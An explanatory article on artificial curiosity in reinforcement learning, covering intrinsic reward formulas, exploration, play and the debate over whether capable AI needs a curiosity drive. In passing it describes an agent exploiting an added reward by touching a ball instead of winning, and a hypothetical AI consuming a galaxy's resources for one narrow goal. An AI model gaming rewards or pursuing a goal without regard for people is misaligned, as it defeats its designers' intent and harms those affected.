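# Building curiosity, exploration and play into artificial agents

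## Curiosity, exploration and play in a learning agent

Artificial curiosity is the attempt to make a computer program seek information for what it can learn, not only to help with a task. Researchers have built such programs since about 1990, mostly by giving them an internal reward for novelty, surprise or better predictions. The work draws on the psychology of curiosity and play, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. A recurring question is whether a designer can build in curiosity, exploration and playfulness as separate mechanisms, or whether all three arise together from a program's goals, memory and training.

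### Learning from reward

An agent is a system that observes, acts and, in most of this work, learns from the results. Everything outside it is the environment. For a robot in an office building, the state could be the room it is in, and its actions could be moves through that room's doors. After each move, it receives a numerical reward, such as 1 for entering one particular room and 0 for entering any other. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as finding the policy that earns the largest expected sum of rewards.

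Most versions of that sum count later rewards for less. If r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ for the one after it, and so on, the agent maximises the expected value of

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so the shorter route wins. With γ at 0 the agent cares only about its very next reward. A γ close to 1 makes it patient, which matters for curiosity, since information usually pays off late.

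The robot starts without a map and has to learn by trial and error. Most algorithms build up information about the best action in each state a little at a time, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes. A common method keeps an estimate V(s) of how much discounted reward the robot can expect from room s onwards. After each move from room s to room s′, it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

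Here r is the reward just received and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The term in brackets is the difference between what the robot just found and what it predicted. When the robot first enters the rewarded room, it raises its estimate for the room it just left. On a later pass, it raises its estimate for the room before that, and so the higher values spread back towards the entrance.

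A robot that has found one route to the reward can exploit what it has learned by taking that route every time, or it can explore, which takes time now but may turn up a shorter way. The simplest compromise is the ε-greedy policy, in which the robot acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated reward. Boltzmann exploration instead makes actions with higher estimates more likely. Murphy compares the two on a choice between actions with estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1. An ε-greedy policy with ε at 0.1 picks the slightly worse action 5% of the time, and would do the same if the estimates were 1 and 9. A Boltzmann policy picks it 45% of the time when the estimates are this close and almost never when they are far apart.

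### Why random search fails when reward is rare

Both methods rely on chance to produce the first success. Suppose the rooms form a single corridor, with the robot at one end and the rewarded room 15 moves away. A robot that goes forward or back at random will need 225 moves on average, the square of the distance. If the room is 100 moves away, it will need 10,000, which is wasteful but feasible in simulation.

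If every room has four doors, one leading onward and three leading back to the entrance, the chance of 15 correct choices in a row is 1 in 4¹⁵, or about one in a billion. Until that happens, every reward and every estimate is 0, so the bracket in the learning rule is 0 too. The robot learns nothing from its failed attempts, and its chance of success stays the same.

Researchers call this problem sparse reward, meaning that task reward is so rare that random actions hardly ever earn it. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, point out that undirected methods work well when nearly every action brings some reward, but become almost useless when reward follows only a long and specific sequence. They add that an agent using these methods tends to stay near its starting point, because each random step is unrelated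 to the last. Murphy calls this "dithering" and describes a simple remedy: repeating a randomly chosen action for several steps. The robot then gets further down the corridor, but it still can't tell a room it has never seen from one it has entered many times.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

The usual way to give the robot that ability is a second reward. An extrinsic reward is the score an agent gets for the task its designers set. An intrinsic reward is a score computed inside the agent, for example for novelty or for learning, whatever the task. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2025, describes a weighted sum of the two as a common approach, and it usually takes this form:

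total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much the intrinsic term counts. (Notation varies. Aubret and colleagues weight each term separately and use β for the task reward.) An intrinsic term that designers add to make an agent explore is called a curiosity bonus.

Suppose the robot earns an intrinsic reward of 1 the first time it enters any room. With β at 0, the robot still searches without guidance. With β at 0.001, each new room adds a thousandth of a point, which breaks the tie between estimates that are all zero and leads the robot to prefer unvisited rooms. This bonus is too small to distract a robot that has found the reward, because at 15 moves' distance and a γ of 0.99, a delay of one move reduces the discounted reward by nearly nine thousandths. With β at 1, however, every unseen room is worth as much as the goal, and the robot does best to tour the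 building first.

Aubret and colleagues adopt a definition in which a reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, regardless of what the information is about or where the reward is computed. They class hunger as internal but extrinsic, because the signal arises inside the animal but serves an outcome in the world. A robot's low-battery alarm would be classed the same way. An intrinsic reward also depends on the agent's own history. The goal room gives a reward of 1 on every visit, but a room is new only the first time the agent enters it.

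### Three words and their roots in psychology

Exploration is any behaviour that brings an agent new information, whatever causes it. The ε-greedy robot explores, although nothing in it responds to novelty. Curiosity is a motive or mechanism, a tendency to seek information because of what can be learned. An agent can even direct its search without an intrinsic reward. Aubret and colleagues cite the principle of "optimism in face of uncertainty", under which an agent treats poorly known actions as promising and so tries them in pursuit of the ordinary task reward. Play is a self-chosen activity with self-made rules or goals, repeated with variation and pursued for its own sake. A robot that has mapped the whole building and keeps crossing it by odd routes it has made up, for no reward, would be a candidate for play.

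Psychologists were slow to study curiosity, exploration and play. Berlyne (1966), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, recalled that until about fifteen years earlier the literature had ignored such behaviour, apart from a few isolated studies, and that the first demonstrations of its frequency and strength unsettled the motivation theories of the time. Those theories traced behaviour to rewards such as food or to bodily drives such as hunger, which did not obviously explain why a rat would leave its food to inspect an unfamiliar cage. Berlyne proposed that something novel, complex or uncertain raises an animal's arousal above a comfortable level, and the animal investigates until the level falls. In dull surroundings, arousal falls too low and the animal looks for stimulation. On this account, an intermediate amount of novelty is best, since too little causes boredom and too much causes alarm.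 The simplest novelty bonus, like that of the robot above, has no such optimum because it always gives more reward for greater novelty.

The term "intrinsic" comes from research on human motivation. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A student who does homework out of interest may work just as hard as one who does it for a parent's approval. To tell the two kinds of motivation apart, experimenters give people a task, tell them the session is over, and leave them alone with the task and some other things to do. Because nothing now depends on the task, experimenters treat more time spent on it as a sign of stronger intrinsic motivation.

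Experiments of this type also found that people's intrinsic motivation for a task tends to fall when they expect a tangible reward for doing it. Ryan and Deci acknowledge a heated debate over this effect, but report that a meta-analysis found it for virtually every type of expected, tangible reward that depended on performance. The two kinds of motivation therefore interact in people, whereas the agent's formula only adds them together, so a larger task reward doesn't change the curiosity bonus. Engineers borrowed the word "intrinsic" from psychology without this interaction, which is one reason to be careful about attributing human traits to an agent with such a bonus.

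Play proved the hardest of the three to define. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, found no clear criteria in the animal literature for telling play from other behaviour, and observers tended to recognise play only in animals that reminded them of themselves. He proposed five criteria, all of which a behaviour must meet in at least one respect:

- It is not fully functional where it occurs, in that some part of it does nothing for current survival.
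- It is spontaneous, voluntary or rewarding in itself.
- It differs from the serious version of the behaviour in form or timing, for instance by being incomplete, exaggerated or early in life.
- The animal repeats it, but not in a rigid pattern.
- It begins when the animal is fed, healthy and under little stress.

By these criteria, Burghardt counts some reptiles and fish as animals that play. A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington would grab old shoes and boxes and shake them, as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them. The criteria describe behaviour and circumstances. Observers can apply them without knowing what the animal feels, so they can at least try them on a machine. Observers can see variation and repetition in a log of actions, but being well fed has only a loose counterpart in a program, perhaps the absence of an assigned task.

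### Agents built on language models

The robot above begins with no knowledge and learns everything from its own moves and rewards. Many recent agents start from a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous body of writing. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. To make it a language-model agent, they connect it to tools or a simulated body and run it in a loop. The model receives a text description of the situation and writes an action, a program carries out the action, and the result is added to the text the model reads before its next step. Such an agent can have knowledge of office buildings before it enters one. It typically receives its goal as a sentence instead of a stream of rewards, and during a task it usually adapts through the growing text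 while the network stays fixed. These differences make the source of any curiosity harder to identify. An agent trained from scratch seeks out new rooms because of its reward, its algorithm or its experience in the building. A language-model agent may do the same because of its instructions, a habit from its later training, or descriptions of curious people in the text it learned from.

### Three questions about separability

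**Can each trait be a distinct part of the design?** A trait is separable in design if it comes from a distinct mechanism that a designer can add or remove. Burghardt lists it as a working assumption of evolutionary psychology that minds consist of specialised modules rather than general-purpose mechanisms. This is difficult to test in animals. In an artificial agent, the curiosity bonus is a term in a formula, and setting β to 0 removes it. Exploration may also have its own part, such as the ε in an ε-greedy policy, or it may not. It is much less clear what the part for play would be.

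**Does changing one trait leave the other traits and the task goal alone?** If so, the mechanism behind that trait is separable in effect. Writing the mechanism as a tidy line of code does not guarantee this. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with an extra reward for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. One form of added reward avoids this problem. It gives every state s a fixed number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Along any route, the additions cancel except for the terms for the start and the end, so the total changes only by a constant and the best policy stays the best. A novelty bonus does not generally have this form. It changes as the agent learns, and it can reward a detour that the task would not.

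**Does an agent need curiosity beyond the task reward?** An agent that aims only at the rewarded room already has a use for information, since it cannot go to a room it has not found. Murphy notes that an agent that tracked its own uncertainty exactly, and planned with it, would balance exploring and exploiting optimally without a bonus, although the computation is usually infeasible. He also notes that agents with a simple learned memory typically do not plan to gather information, but that this behaviour can arise through meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks and so learns how to learn a new one. If that happens reliably, a separate curiosity mechanism may be helpful in hard cases but not necessary.

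Several kinds of evidence bear on these three questions, but none answers all of them. Mathematical theory can establish when task reward alone makes information worth seeking, but only for idealised agents. Experiments that add a curiosity bonus, or let agents set their own goals, can isolate a mechanism's effect in a particular environment, while experiments without a bonus test whether exploration appears anyway. Comparisons with children and adults can reveal whether agents search as people do, though similar behaviour may have different causes. Studies of language models cover the agents now most widely used, but the effects of their training are the hardest to separate. Observations of these agents without a task are the closest to the conditions in which animals play. Safety research examines the task goal itself, and whether people can still direct and correct a more curious agent.

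## How curiosity is written as a reward

The robot in the office building earned one point each time it entered a new room. Since about 1990, researchers have proposed many alternatives to that rule, based on surprise, learning, uncertainty or control. Each formula supplies the intrinsic term in the total reward without changing the learning algorithm, so a designer can swap one kind of curiosity for another. Aubret and colleagues classify formulas as surprise if they depend on the agent's predictions, and as novelty if they depend on where it has been. Two formulas that both sound like curiosity can make the same agent go to different places and stay there.

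### Visit counts

An agent can keep a tally, N(s), of its visits to each state s. A common bonus is

β/√N(s)

where β is the weight on the intrinsic reward. With β at 1, a room gives the robot 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics: the typical error in an average of N independent measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus fades about as fast as the robot's uncertainty about a room's average reward. The robot favours unfamiliar rooms but goes back to each one a few times, which helps if what it finds there varies by chance.

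Counting works only when states repeat. A robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so every count stays at 1 and the bonus is the same everywhere. Practical versions have to estimate how closely a new image resembles earlier ones. Counts also don't measure whether there is anything left to learn in a room, so the robot gets the same bonus for an empty cupboard as for a library. Aubret and colleagues describe another failure, called detachment. If an agent leaves a distant area before collecting all the bonus there, it can forget that any was left.

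### Prediction error

A second family needs no tally. The agent trains a model f that predicts the next observation o′ from the current observation o and the action a, and its reward is the squared error of that prediction:

intrinsic reward = ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖²

The agent seeks out whatever it predicts badly. As it learns, its prediction error falls and it moves on. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early version of this idea. Neural networks can make such predictions from camera images. Several later methods build on the idea, including random network distillation, in which the agent predicts the output of a fixed random network instead of the next observation.

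Schmidhuber (2008) later wrote in *Driven by Compression Progress* that this first design "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the model would improve wherever its error was high. This assumption fails when outcomes are random. Suppose the robot finds three objects on a table: a lamp it already understands, a mechanical puzzle it can learn, and a fair coin it can toss. The lamp's error is 0. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the robot practises.

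| Visit | Puzzle: error | Puzzle: improvement | Coin: error | Coin: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 |

An error-seeking robot starts with the puzzle, because the puzzle's first two errors, 0.64 and 0.32, are both larger than the coin's 0.25. Once the puzzle's error drops to 0.16, the coin gives more reward, and the robot tosses it from then on. Planning further ahead does not help. If the puzzle's error keeps halving, the rewards from all possible visits to it add up to 1.28. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, tossing the coin forever gives a total reward of 0.25/(1 − 0.99), or 25.

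An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a screen of static, because it can never predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes it as a confusion between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the world that no amount of data removes. The paper models each observation as a predictable part plus noise. As the noise grows, it makes up more of the error that the agent is rewarded for. The noise may come from one place in the environment, or the agent may be able to produce it anywhere, as if it held the television's remote control.

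Whether something counts as noise also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber gives the example of the decimal digits of π. A short program can compute them all, but a simple statistical learner that sees only the last few digits can't predict the next one better than chance. The digits look as random as coin flips to that learner, but an agent that can search for programs could look for one that generates them.

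### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward improvement instead of error:

intrinsic reward = error before learning − error after learning

In the example, the puzzle now gives the robot rewards of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, while the coin and the lamp give it nothing. The robot works at the puzzle until it has little left to learn, and its total reward there never exceeds the initial error of 0.64. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, built an agent of this type, which learned from experience to predict where it would learn something and sought out those situations. In an artificial environment with chance outcomes, it could outperform earlier systems that trained their models by methods such as random search.

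The 2008 paper restates the idea in terms of data compression. An agent that can predict its observations can store them in fewer bits, so its reward is the number of bits that a better model saves on its whole history h:

intrinsic reward = C(old model, h) − C(new model, h)

where C is the number of bits needed. A dark room compresses perfectly from the start and a screen of static never compresses, so neither holds the agent's attention. Berlyne's preference for intermediate novelty falls out of this definition without anyone having to specify the ideal amount. Schmidhuber goes further and argues that the same reward explains music, art, science and jokes. If that is right, fun might need no mechanism of its own. But the paper's support for this wider claim is largely anecdotal, such as Schmidhuber's memory of grinning at each improvement while learning to juggle, and it proposes psychological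 experiments that would test the claim properly.

Learning progress is hard to measure in practice. A fair comparison requires running the old model and the new one on the same data. Schmidhuber's formula uses the entire history, which grows with every step, and the evaluation may take so long that the reward arrives well after the actions that earned it. The agent then has to work out which actions those were. It also can't tell from a single error whether an object is promising, since an error of 0.64 could come from a puzzle or from noise. If the agent makes no progress on a puzzle in the first fifty attempts, the puzzle looks like a coin during that time, and a progress-seeking agent may give up on it.

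Chance can also make the measured progress negative when the robot has learned something. Suppose the robot's prediction for the coin improves from 0.7 to the correct 0.5, and the next toss is heads. The old prediction would have had an error of 0.09 and the new one has an error of 0.25, so the measured progress is −0.16. Hou and colleagues prove that comparing with a single earlier model can give negative results like this. They add a second network that estimates the previous model's average error in each situation. The reward is that estimate minus the current error, and for pure noise the two should cancel on average. They also take logarithms of the errors, which changes when the agent loses interest, because each halving of the puzzle's error now gives the same reward, about 0.69, until the error stops falling.

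Hou and colleagues first tested their progress-based reward on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 always led to the same image and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward fell to about zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps, and a method that rewards states unlike those in memory kept giving higher rewards for the random digits. They then ran agents in a simulated three-room maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward. With a wall of flickering static in the middle room, the progress-seeking agent visited 1,434 positions on average, more than any other agent. Without the static, the memory-based method was slightly ahead with 1,276.

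In another test, which used a simulated car on a hilly track, an agent that seeks disagreement among several predictors covered 91% of the possible states when there was no noise, while the progress-seeking agent covered 77%. When one of the actions produced random observations, the progress-seeking agent did better, covering 67% against 61%. That lead is uncertain because there were only five runs and the progress-seeking agent's results varied widely. Rewarding progress seems to protect an agent from noise, but it can be slower than cruder methods when there is no noise.

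### Information gain

An agent that represents its own uncertainty can measure learning more directly. Information gain is the expected reduction in an agent's uncertainty about its world. After each observation, the agent compares its beliefs before and after. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, use the formula

intrinsic reward = Σ P_old(s′) log [P_old(s′) / P_new(s′)]

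where P_old and P_new are the agent's probabilities for each possible next state s′ before and after the update, and the sum covers all of them. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the beliefs stay the same and grows as they move apart. Schmidhuber dates its use as a curiosity reward to 1995, in joint work with Storck and others. Ten years later, Baldi and Itti named the idea "Bayesian surprise" and used it to explain some patterns in where people look.

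Information gain differs from ordinary surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. Suppose the robot knows nothing about the coin and starts by giving heads a probability of 0.5. With the updating rule that Gruaz and colleagues use, one toss of heads raises this to 0.75, and the information gain is 0.14. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, one more toss hardly changes the estimate. The information gain is then about 0.00005, but the surprise is still 0.69. A robot rewarded for information gain is therefore interested in the coin only until it learns whether the coin is fair.

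Information gain is arguably the formula closest to the ordinary meaning of curiosity, but it requires the agent to track a full set of beliefs. Although this is easy with two outcomes, Hou and colleagues note that for camera images it takes statistical models that need a lot of computation and are hard to scale up. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about noise, their own learning-progress reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Once the agent has learned everything it can, information gain is zero for every action, and an agent with no other reward acts at random.

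### State entropy

Some researchers define the aim over the agent's whole pattern of movement. If p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the entropy of its visits is

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

which is highest when it spends equal time everywhere. A robot that divides its time equally among four rooms has an entropy of 2 bits. One that spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others has 1.36 bits. To raise the figure, a designer can pay the robot −log p(s) for entering room s. In the second case this is 3.3 bits for a neglected room and 0.5 for the favourite. The average of these payments is the entropy itself, so a patient agent that maximises them should end up visiting all states about equally often.

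A robot with this reward never stops patrolling, whereas one seeking information gain eventually has no preference about where it goes. Patrolling is useful in a world that changes. Gruaz and colleagues show that visiting states equally often also minimises the average time before the agent returns to a state. In the example, that time is 4 moves for the robot that visits states evenly and nearly 8 for the one that doesn't. But the agent also keeps returning to places where nothing ever happens. And if each frame of static counts as a separate state, a television provides an endless supply of rarely visited states.

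### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a quite different quantity in 2005. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. For a single step from state s, it is

E(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next state before the action is known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty once it is known. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could mix its actions. A room with four doors to four different rooms has an empowerment of 2 bits. The empowerment is 0 if all four doors lead to the same corridor, or if each door opens onto a room chosen at random, because the agent's choice then makes no difference.

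An agent that maximises empowerment is therefore safe from the noisy television. It would prefer the lamp on the table, whose switch reliably gives it 1 bit of control, to the coin, whose result it can't influence. But it has no reason to leave a well-connected room once it has found one. An agent that has to learn its surroundings faces a worse problem, because before it has tried the doors in a new room, it has no evidence that they lead to different places. It therefore estimates the room's empowerment as 0 and stays away. As Gruaz and colleagues point out, most work on empowerment assumes that the agent already knows how its actions work, and the measure's original purpose was to guide agents towards control, not knowledge.

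### Which reward serves which aim

Gruaz and colleagues compared these rewards in generated mazes of 100 states, made of corridors and four rooms. A room could be a sink, with 50 extra one-way connections leading into it; a source, with 50 leading out; stochastic, so that actions there sent the agent to a random neighbouring state; or neutral. The agents started without a map, built one by counting the outcomes of their actions, and replanned after every move. Each agent pursued one of six intrinsic rewards: novelty (the −log p(s) above), surprise, information gain, empowerment, or one of two more recent proposals. The researchers scored each agent on three aims: discovering every state, building an accurate map, and visiting all states equally.

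No reward was best in every maze. Across 135 types of maze, information gain was best on average for discovering states and for map accuracy, and novelty was best for visiting states equally, but a maze's features could change this ranking. In mazes with a sink, novelty-seeking agents discovered states fastest, because agents seeking surprise or information gain kept trying every action, and many actions led back into the sink. In mazes with a source room, novelty-seeking agents built poorer maps because they avoided returning to the one room where most of the connections started. Rearranging one maze from a straight line into a branching tree moved novelty from among the best rewards to among the worst for discovery and map accuracy.

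Surprise-seekers spent much of their time in the stochastic room, as expected from the coin example. Empowerment-seekers did badly on all three aims and mostly stayed in places they had already visited. Given a correct map, they moved to the source room, which has the most exits.

One result shows the risk of inferring an agent's motive from a short observation. Along the same random walk, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the agent was still learning. Yet agents that pursued these two rewards behaved very differently over thousands of steps, because small differences in the signal determined where each agent settled.

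An equal mix of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three aims, and the authors suggest that these are the two main axes of curiosity. They also hid a goal in the maze. Information-gain seekers did best when the goal was there from the start, or when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told where. When the goal appeared without notice, novelty-seekers found it sooner because they were still patrolling. A mix weighted towards information gain did nearly as well as the best agent in all three cases.

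These agents had advantages that most learning systems lack, including perfect memory and efficient planning. The randomness of their choices was also tuned separately for each combination of reward, aim and type of maze. The agents were given a fixed list of 100 states, so no novelty-seeking agent was tested on a screen that showed a new picture each time. The finding that the ranking depends on the environment probably carries over to larger systems, but the mixture's success is less certain to do so.

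### Specific curiosity

All these rewards incline an agent towards new or informative experience in general. Curiosity can also mean the wish to know one particular thing. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a picture of a mug whose writing is partly out of view. A reader who wants to see the rest of the writing turns the page, where a second picture shows the other side. An intrinsic reward attached to the first picture would instead encourage an agent to go back to it. Most intrinsic rewards do not distinguish between the situation that raises a question and the one that answers it, though these are usually different.

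A longer companion paper, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, draws on research with people and animals to propose five properties:

- Directedness: the learner takes actions that it expects to lead to the answer.
- Cessation when satisfied: once it has the answer, it stops looking for it.
- Voluntary exposure: it chooses situations that are likely to make it curious, as people do when they buy mystery novels.
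- Transience: the curiosity also ends if something else takes the learner's attention.
- Coherent long-term learning: its questions tend to build on what it already knows.

The evidence for these properties is uneven. For directedness, the paper cites an experiment in which more people took the stairs when a trivia question was posted beside a lift and its answer in the stairwell. But it notes that few studies have checked whether curiosity stops once people have their answer.

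Their prototype has the first three properties. It moves around a grid of 11 by 11 squares with no task reward. The central square, which plays the part of a bookshop, makes the agent curious and assigns it a target square near the top of the grid, which plays the part of the answer. The agent computes a temporary set of values that rise towards the target and follows them there by the shortest route. On arrival it deletes them. A separate, lasting set of values guides it the rest of the time, and a change to the usual learning rule raises the lasting value of squares that the agent passes through while curious:

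V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s) − V_curious(s)]

Because the temporary values V_curious are zero or negative, subtracting them adds to the lasting values V(s). The squares furthest from the answer gain the most. After 5,000 steps, the central square, where each search begins, had the highest lasting value, while the targets stayed near zero. The agent had learned to return to the central square rather than to places where it had already found answers.

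The paper then reports what happened when one property was removed at a time. Without directedness, the agent reached an average of 1.2 targets per trial, and none in nearly half the trials. Without cessation, it walked to its first target and stayed there for the remaining 4,996 steps. Without voluntary exposure, it reached about 54 targets, still far fewer than the complete agent. A programmer can remove any of the three properties by deleting a few lines of code, but at least in this small world, removing one changed how much the others could achieve.

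The prototype leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is noticing that you don't know something and guessing where to find out. Its designers hard-coded which square arouses curiosity and where the answers can be, and they gave the agent a perfect map. The objection to intrinsic rewards is also stronger against some formulas than others. An agent can receive a bonus for a new state only after seeing it, when the state is no longer new. But an agent with a model of its world can estimate in advance how much it would learn from each route, and Ady and colleagues credit one such method from 2019 with planning towards novel events. Information gain also fades as a question is settled. The standard formulas still don't commit the agent to one question over others that might teach it just as much.

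Depending on the definition of curiosity, the robot at the table could divide its visits equally among the three objects, toss the coin forever, work on the puzzle until it is solved, or switch the lamp on and off. Researchers have seriously proposed each of these definitions. They can work out the differences mathematically before anyone builds the robot, but they can't work out in the same way which definition would help a real learner, because that depends on the surroundings, the aim, and how well a neural network can estimate the quantity in the formula.

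## Does an agent need a separate drive to explore?

An agent that pursues only its task can still have a reason to look around. Suppose a machine has two arms and the agent may pull ten times. Arm A always pays 0.6. Arm B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal odds, and the agent doesn't know which. If it pulls A throughout, it earns 6. If it tries B first, it learns everything there is to know about the machine. It then stays with B if B paid, and otherwise uses A for the other nine pulls. Its expected total is

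0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (9 × 0.6) = 7.7

This sum includes no reward for novelty or surprise. The first pull of B yields less reward on average than a pull of A, but the agent makes it because the result can guide its later choices.

The value of information is how much more task reward an agent can expect if it learns something before deciding. If someone told the agent at the start which kind of arm B was, it could expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is 2 more than it could expect without being told. If it has to pull B to find out, it loses 0.6 half the time, or 0.3 on average, which leaves 7.7. With one pull left, knowing B's kind would add only 0.2, less than the 0.3 lost by testing, so the agent should take A. With two pulls left, knowing would add 0.4, so trying B is the better choice.

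The agent avoids the noisy television for the same reason. If B gave a reward of 1 or 0 at random on every pull, one result wouldn't help predict the next, so the agent wouldn't try it. It would also ignore an arm that it knew could never give more than 0.5, however unsure it was of the exact amount. An agent rewarded for information gain would investigate that arm, because its reward doesn't depend on whether the information is useful.

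### The ideal explorer

The general version of this strategy is the Bayes-adaptive optimal policy. The agent starts with a probability for each world it might be in and updates these probabilities after every observation. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, counting what it will learn along the way and how it will use that knowledge. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, treat the agent's state as a pair: its physical situation s and its whole history h of observations, actions and rewards. They define the value of the information in that history as

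V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)

where V* is the reward that the ideal agent can expect from then on, and h₀ is the history it had at the start. An agent that watches television may fill its history with facts, but the difference stays at zero if none of them helps it earn more. If it searches an empty part of a maze, the difference is positive, because it can confine its search to the rest.

In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed. It can eat there for a reward of 21, or crawl to a neighbouring bush at a penalty of 5, with a 10% chance that the bush has better food. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, the ideal caterpillar checks the bush, returns if the food is no better, and never leaves the weed again. With a lower discount factor, it stays on the weed and never learns whether the bush is better. Ideal exploration therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent discovers the best policy,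 because the agent explores only when it expects to gain by it.

The difficulty is the amount of calculation. An agent with two actions, each with two possible results, could have any of four histories after one step and any of about a billion after 15. The ideal agent has to plan through all of them, because each would leave it with different beliefs. With the two-armed machine, the histories reduce to three cases (B unknown, B good, B bad). A robot that learns from camera images has no such shortcut. It would also need sensible starting probabilities for every building it might be in. Practical agents therefore use approximations, and some learn to explore through training on many tasks, without a bonus. According to Lidayan and colleagues, intrinsic rewards are popular because common learning algorithms ignore the value of information, and a bonus for novelty or prediction error is a rough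 substitute for it.

### Curious behaviour without a curious mind

In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues more broadly that a capable AI would need to behave in curious ways but wouldn't necessarily value curiosity for its own sake. Soares thinks people confuse three things: curiosity as something they enjoy and value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution produced, and curiosity as a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world. A capable AI would need the behaviours, such as noticing when something surprised it and investigating until it had an explanation. Soares compares this to survival. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid trucks even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee if a truck hits it. Soares doesn't rule out that an AI might develop something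 like a human drive.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the argument in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the objection that some discoveries are too unexpected for any calculation to recommend the search. For example, a curious person might dig at an odd patch of soil for no reason and find treasure. They reply that such hunches come from instincts that evolution shaped according to what had been useful to investigate. Another mind could study the same history and adopt a policy, such as always checking a strange squawk in the bathroom but digging up discoloured soil only when digging is easy. It might choose better than people do, since human curiosity is older than science, and students who enjoy stories about Thor often find the mathematics of lightning boring.

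On this view, a mind that already accounts for unexpected benefits would gain nothing by adding a pleasant feeling to the search. The supplement compares this to taking a drug that delights you whenever you open a car door. The drug would not improve your shopping trips, and you might open and close the door all day. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation.

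They apply the same reasoning to boredom. An AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake, and can't work out the recipe in advance, might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind without repeating one. Once the expected improvement from trying another became negligible, it would make the best one forever. People would find that life unbearably dull, but the AI would have no reason to care.

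The two-armed machine proves that an agent can explore without a separate drive. The prediction that advanced AI will work this way is less certain, because it assumes that calculation is the more efficient method, and the exact calculation is usually infeasible. A real mind would have to use learned rules of thumb about what is worth investigating, and from outside these could look much like a drive. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information, though probably not human ones. Their argument also leaves less room for play than for curiosity. An agent that calculates the value of information has reasons to experiment and practise, but it stops when it expects no further benefit, whereas play is pursued for its own sake.

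The essayist Gwern replied to Soares in a comment, also published as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. Gwern draws on a hypothesis from *Reward is enough*, by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Gwern thinks curiosity is a drive that emerges only for particular agents in particular environments. The environment must be unpredictable but still learnable. The agent must be able to use what it learns, live long enough for learning to be worthwhile, and remember what it found. In the two-armed machine, for example, trying B is pointless if the agent already knows what B pays, can't switch arms, has one pull left, or forgets the result.

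Gwern explains play in a similar way. A kitten has to practise pouncing because it can't be given a copy of an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with a copy of a trained network and need only a few seconds to adjust to its new body. A fleet of such robots might not need curious members either. Each robot could act on one theory of the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others would learn from the outcome. The fleet would explore even though none of its members sought information. This challenges the idea that play is a natural part of any intelligence, but the argument is only about what play is for. A network might still learn playful behaviour as a side effect of something else, such as imitating people.

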